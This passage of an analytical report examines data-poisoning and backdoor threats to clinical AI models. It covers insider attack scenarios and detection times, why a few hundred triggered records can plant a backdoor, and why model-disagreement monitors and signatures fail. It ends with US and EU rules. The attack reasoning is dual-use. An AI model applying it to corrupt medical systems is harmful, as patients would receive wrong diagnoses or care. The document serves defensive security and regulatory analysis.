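The absence of reported failures would be more informative if devices kept better records. The FDA rules reproduced with the Omnipod 5 summary require insulin-dosing programs to store at least their commands, malfunctions, alarms and connection failures. This minimum list does not include changes to learned settings. An investigator could try to reconstruct those changes from the stored doses, but would need the maker's formula. Saving the old and new baselines and the data behind each change would let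 the investigator check whether a false reading had altered later doses.

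## Threat analyses, rules and standards

Security researchers have no confirmed attack on a clinical model to study, so they estimate the danger from laboratory experiments and their knowledge of hospitals. Their threat analyses describe who could attack, what access an attacker would need and how long the damage might go unnoticed. Regulators also have few cases to learn from when they write rules for learning systems.

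### Eight hypothetical attacks

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) drew on 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 to construct eight attacks. The typical attacker is an insider, such as a radiology technician or data analyst, who can add records as part of the job but cannot access the model's code.

| What the attacker poisons | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
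|---|---|---|
| X-ray model, through the image archive | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Clinical language model, through staff feedback | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler, through false feedback | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Pathology model that several hospitals train jointly | More than 1 year | Medium |
| Visit notes, through hundreds of fake patients | More than 1 year, or never | Low |
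| Organ allocation, through records of past decisions | 3–5 years | Low |
| Intensive care triage, through records of past crises | More than 1 year | Low |
| Purchased base model, through its vendor | More than 1 year | Medium |

Abtahi and colleagues state that these are projections, not documented incidents. None of the eight scenarios was rated "high", which would have required direct support from studies relevant to health care. The times come from expert judgement, although the paper's summary gives the 6 to 12 months in the same sentence as experimental findings. Other passages give 6 to 24 or 12 to 24 months.

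The estimates are still useful for planning. If a backdoor might go unnoticed for a year, a hospital has to keep its checkpoints and the records behind each update for longer than that. Otherwise it may have no clean version to return to.

### How far 100 to 500 records go

The paper's main claim is that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care model, however large the dataset, with success rates typically of 60% or more. Most of the supporting experiments used simulations or standard collections of text or everyday pictures, and only one group included any medical images. The 250-document result supports the claim for language models, and about 47 images were enough in the chest X-ray test.

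Abtahi and colleagues attribute the fixed number to repetition. If training goes through the data three to five times, 250 poisoned samples give the model 750 to 1,250 exposures to the backdoor. But the clean samples are repeated just as often, so repetition does not explain why adding more of them does not dilute the poison. A likelier reason is that no clean record contradicts the backdoor. If a trigger appears only in the 250 false records, every record containing it trains the model to make the same association.

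This is a problem for the X-ray scenario, in which an insider adds 250 to 300 poisoned images to a million so that the model misses pneumonia in one demographic group. If the million include 10,000 genuine images of pneumonia in that group and the attacker adds 250 more labelled "healthy", only 2.4% of the group's pneumonia images have the wrong label. A model that learned the labels in proportion would still give such images a 98% probability of pneumonia. To do more harm, the attacker would need a trigger that genuine images lack, and the model would then fail only on images that contain it.

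Other attacks also depend on the share of false records. The warfarin attacks used 8% to 20%, and larger batches weakened the attack on the simulated robots. The figure of 100 to 500 is therefore a reasonable planning assumption for backdoors but not for poisoning in general.

The share of false records also depends on where the screen runs. Abtahi and colleagues describe 50 institutions that each contribute 20,000 records, with 250 false records added at one institution. The false records make up 1.2% of that institution's records but only 0.025% of the pooled data, a 'share' that Abtahi and colleagues call invisible to statistical anomaly detection.

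For the X-ray scenario, the paper recommends input validation and spectral signatures as the main defence. In the earlier spectral score example, false records that made up 1% of the data stood out only if the trigger shifted them by more than 17.4. By the same formula, the shift would have to exceed about 110 in the pooled data but only about 16 in the single institution's data. Each institution should therefore screen its own records before pooling.

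### Disagreement between models

Abtahi and colleagues' own proposal is to run several different models on the same cases and watch where they disagree. It uses MEDLEY, a framework that Abtahi and Seoane had helped to develop earlier, which shows clinicians the minority answers instead of averaging them away. For the X-ray scenario, the group would consist of the current model, its two previous versions and models from other vendors. The screen would work as follows:

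1. During normal operation, record how often the models disagree, overall and for each group of patients.
2. Look for a significant rise, especially one that affects a single group, starts suddenly or concerns one type of decision.
3. Have clinicians find out whether the cause is difficult cases, a better model or poisoning.

Suppose the models normally disagree on 4% of cases, and a hospital takes 10,000 X-rays in a quarter. That gives about 400 disagreements, with a standard deviation of 20. If a poisoned update makes the model miss 20 cases in a group of 500 patients, the total rises to 420, which could easily be chance. Within the group, however, disagreements rise from 20 to 40, an increase of more than four standard deviations. As with testing many inputs, checking many groups produces more false alarms.

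A learning system could make this comparison before an update goes live, using the updated copy as one of the models. It could also run the old and new versions on the incoming training records, because a test set probably lacks the trigger, while the false records contain it. If the false records are mislabeled, the new version may have learned to predict those labels while the old version does not. The two versions would also differ where the update corrected a genuine mistake, so someone would have to review the differences. This check could miss an attack that leaves every label correct, like the one on CIFAR-10 pictures.

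The method fails when the models are wrong on the same cases. Suppose three models are each wrong on 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong at once on about one case in 8,000. If a shared fault accounts for one percentage point of each model's 5% error rate, that rises to about one case in 100.

Abtahi and colleagues argue that models with different architectures, training algorithms and data are unlikely to have the same weaknesses. The difference in data probably matters most. Their survey describes successful poisoning of many architectures, so if a hospital retrains three different models on the same false records, all three could learn the same backdoor.

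They suggest that if different models agree with one another but differ from older versions, the change is probably legitimate. But a hospital would see the same pattern if one set of false records had poisoned all the models. Models from different vendors are not necessarily independent. In the last scenario, an attacker poisons a base model that 50 to 200 institutions use, and vendors who build on that model would pass on the same backdoor.

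Comparing a model with its past versions works only while at least one of them is clean. If the first poisoned version goes live in January and the system updates quarterly, the oldest of the three versions compared is still clean in April, but by July all three are poisoned. A system that updates daily would reach that point in two days. Keeping the original approved version in the comparison avoids this, although that version will disagree with newer ones more often as patients and practice change.

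Abtahi and colleagues state that none of their configurations has been validated, and they have not assessed how much computing these require. They also list the number of alerts and the false-alarm rate as open questions. Until someone tests the method on poisoned and clean updates, a hospital could use it to choose cases for review but not to approve updates automatically.

They also recommend models that produce measurements people can check. Their example is Dynasmile, a program that reduces a video of a smile to 13 landmarks on the face and 8 measurements. A poisoned version that put a landmark in an anatomically impossible place would be easy to catch, but one that moved it by a plausible amount would be harder to detect, just as a false creatinine of 1.3 passes a range check.

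### Privacy law and checks across patients

In the fake-patient scenario, an attacker recruits 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. Software writes up each consultation, and the health system later trains its models on the notes. At $100 to $400 a person, the attack would cost $20,000 to $200,000. Each visit would look genuine, and only comparing notes across patients could reveal that many had used the same unusual phrases.

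Abtahi and colleagues argue that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and GDPR, the EU's data protection law, hinder this comparison. They write that most institutions avoid large searches of identifiable records for unusual patterns because of the compliance risk. A hospital may also need evidence of an attack to justify the search that would find it. Anti-discrimination laws make it even harder to flag patients as suspicious or refuse them care.

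Abtahi and colleagues note that both laws permit processing for health care operations and legitimate security interests, and they call the difficulties operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers. A system that trains on thousands of patients' notes already processes them together, so checking incoming notes for repeated phrases need not give anyone new access. The hospital would still have to confirm that its legal basis for training covers the check.

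GDPR's limits on automated decisions apply to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Leaving a note out of an update does not change that patient's care, so those limits are a weaker objection to quarantining data than to labelling patients as frauds. Many screens also do not need patient identities. For example, a hospital can count missing results or compare two blood analysers without knowing which patients the samples came from.

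Fake patients are harder to detect when the data come from several hospitals. If 300 fake patients spread their visits over ten health systems, each system sees about 30, and the systems may not notice the pattern unless they share records. Secure aggregation causes a similar problem in federated learning because it hides each site's update from the central server.

Abtahi and colleagues extend this concern to the European Health Data Space, which links health data across the EU's 27 countries. They imagine three to five compromised countries poisoning a jointly trained model, and want the European Commission to require robust aggregation in rules due by March 2027. Krum's guarantee would cover five hostile countries, because 27 is greater than 2 × 5 + 2, but Krum would not stop poisoned updates that stay within the normal range.

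The European Union's 2026 Digital Omnibus, which amends its AI Act, lets makers and hospitals process sensitive personal data under strict conditions to detect and correct bias, but not to search for poisoning. For hospitals, it singles out systems whose outputs influence their future inputs. A hospital could use this permission to check whether its screen rejects more correct records from one ethnic group than from another. It may do so only if other data would not be enough, and it must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

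### Proof of origin

Provenance controls record where data came from and who has changed them. An access log lists each person or program that created, viewed or edited a record, and when. A hash is a short code computed from a record, and in practice any change to the record produces a different code. To create a digital signature, a device signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the record came from the holder of the secret key and has not changed since it was signed.

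Hashes can also protect the order and completeness of a whole series of records:

h_n = H(h_{n−1}, record_n)

where H is the hash function. Each code depends on the one before, so altering record 500 changes every code from h₅₀₀ onwards. Someone who controls the whole database could recompute them all, so the hospital has to store some of the codes where that person cannot change them.

If the analyser in Suining had signed the result "456.56F", the signature would have stopped matching when staff deleted the F, and a learning system could have quarantined the result. But a signature added by the database after the deletion would have been valid, even though the value was 100 times too high. Legitimate unit conversions also change a record, so the software has to keep the signed original and log each conversion.

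A valid signature shows who or what produced a record, not that the record is true. A badly calibrated analyser signs its wrong results, and the motion sensor on the cooling fan could have signed its false vibration data. The fake patients' notes would have correct signatures from real clinics. Signatures on purchased models have the same limit. Abtahi and colleagues cite the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders inserted malicious code during a software company's build process, and customers received it in an official update with the company's valid signature.

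Provenance is most useful when combined with other checks. It lets a hospital limit how many records one account can add to an update, and it shows which updates used data from an analyser that later turns out to be faulty. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance, reissued in 2026, similarly recommends checking that incoming data are unaltered, well formed and within safe ranges. The guidance is not binding, but US device law requires makers of internet-connected devices to have a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses.

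### Rules in the United States

A December 2022 law lets makers change a device without a new authorisation if the change follows a predetermined change control plan, which FDA reviews together with the device. FDA issued guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*.

The December guidance covers both updates that people approve and updates that software makes automatically, which it calls continuous learning. A plan has three parts:

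- a description of the planned changes
- a modification protocol, which sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

The FDA does not prohibit automatic updates, but according to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), a plan should contain only a limited number of changes and state whether each is automatic or manual. A system that could change in any way in response to its data would be hard to describe in such a plan.

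A screen for incoming records would belong in the modification protocol. RegDesk's list of the protocol's components, taken from an earlier draft, puts data management first. FDA gives more detail about testing the finished update. Test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. Such a test can catch a batch that is bad throughout but can miss a backdoor, so the records also need to be screened.

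The guidance is not binding in itself. In FDA guidance, "should" means recommended but not required, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), and the law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the August version also creates no legally enforceable duties. If a maker departs from an authorised plan, however, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. FDA's examples of departures include failures in data management or retraining and failure to meet the performance criteria.

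A maker who writes a screen into the plan is therefore bound to use it. This may tempt makers to promise less screening, or none. FDA can counter this when it reviews the plan, because it must be satisfied that each planned change keeps the device safe and effective. A maker can also hold back a suspect update without applying for permission, because choosing not to make an authorised change does not count as a departure from the plan.

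The law also limits bio-creep between products. When a maker seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with one that has a plan, it must use the older device's version from before any changes under the plan. Within a single device, the maker's acceptance criteria still have to stop small losses from adding up over successive updates.

Abtahi and colleagues criticise US and EU rules for lacking specific requirements to test medical AI against deliberate attacks, and say existing frameworks focus mainly on performance drift. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI device life cycles does list data poisoning among the threats makers should consider, but as a draft it created no duty to screen records or to test a device with poisoned data.

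In October 2021, US, Canadian and British regulators published Good Machine Learning Practice, a set of ten advisory principles. Principle 10 calls for monitoring models in use and controlling the risks of retraining, such as overfitting, bias and drift. Those controls could include screening input data, but the principle does not specify this. AAMI, a US standards body for medical technology, publishes consensus reports such as CR515, which manufacturers have no general legal duty to follow.

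### Rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act goes further in that it makes protection against poisoning a legal duty. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page sets three requirements for high-risk AI systems that bear on screening:

- They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings.
- If they continue to learn in use, their makers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs.
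- Their security must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data.

The first requirement covers accidents such as unit errors, and the third covers poisoning. A screen before each update would be a natural way to "prevent" and "detect" such attacks, but the article does not require one or specify when detection must happen. A maker might also cite the words "where appropriate" to argue that testing the updated model is enough.

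The article's general duty on security concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties", but Abtahi and colleagues' typical attacker is a member of staff with permission to add records. The sentence on poisoning does not repeat the limit to third parties, so it may cover insiders, but this is unclear.

The wording on feedback loops is also too narrow, because it refers only to "possibly biased outputs". In the example of the 100 warnings, correct predictions made the labels misleading. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes feedback loops more broadly, as any case in which a model's outputs influence the distribution of its later data. Under that description, a maker would also have to deal with the effects of correct predictions.

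Article 15 does not yet bind makers of medical devices. The Omnibus postponed it to 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of a product such as a medical device, or is itself the product, if the product needs assessment by an outside body. Devices already on sale by then have a grace period. According to the European Union's explanation, a maker can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements as long as its design stays unchanged.

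It is unclear how the grace period applies to a device that changes itself. The period depends on whether the design has undergone a "significant change". Elsewhere, the AI Act uses a different term, "substantial modification", which excludes changes the maker set out in advance. If routine updates do not count as design changes, a learning system released in July 2028 could keep learning for years without having to meet Article 15.

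The duties may also change before they apply. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit some of the AI Act's requirements, including Article 15, where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify how. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess medical devices, says that for now the Act's requirements remain directly applicable to developers. But Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the primary framework for medical AI. Protection against poisoning would then depend on how much of Article 15 device law incorporated.
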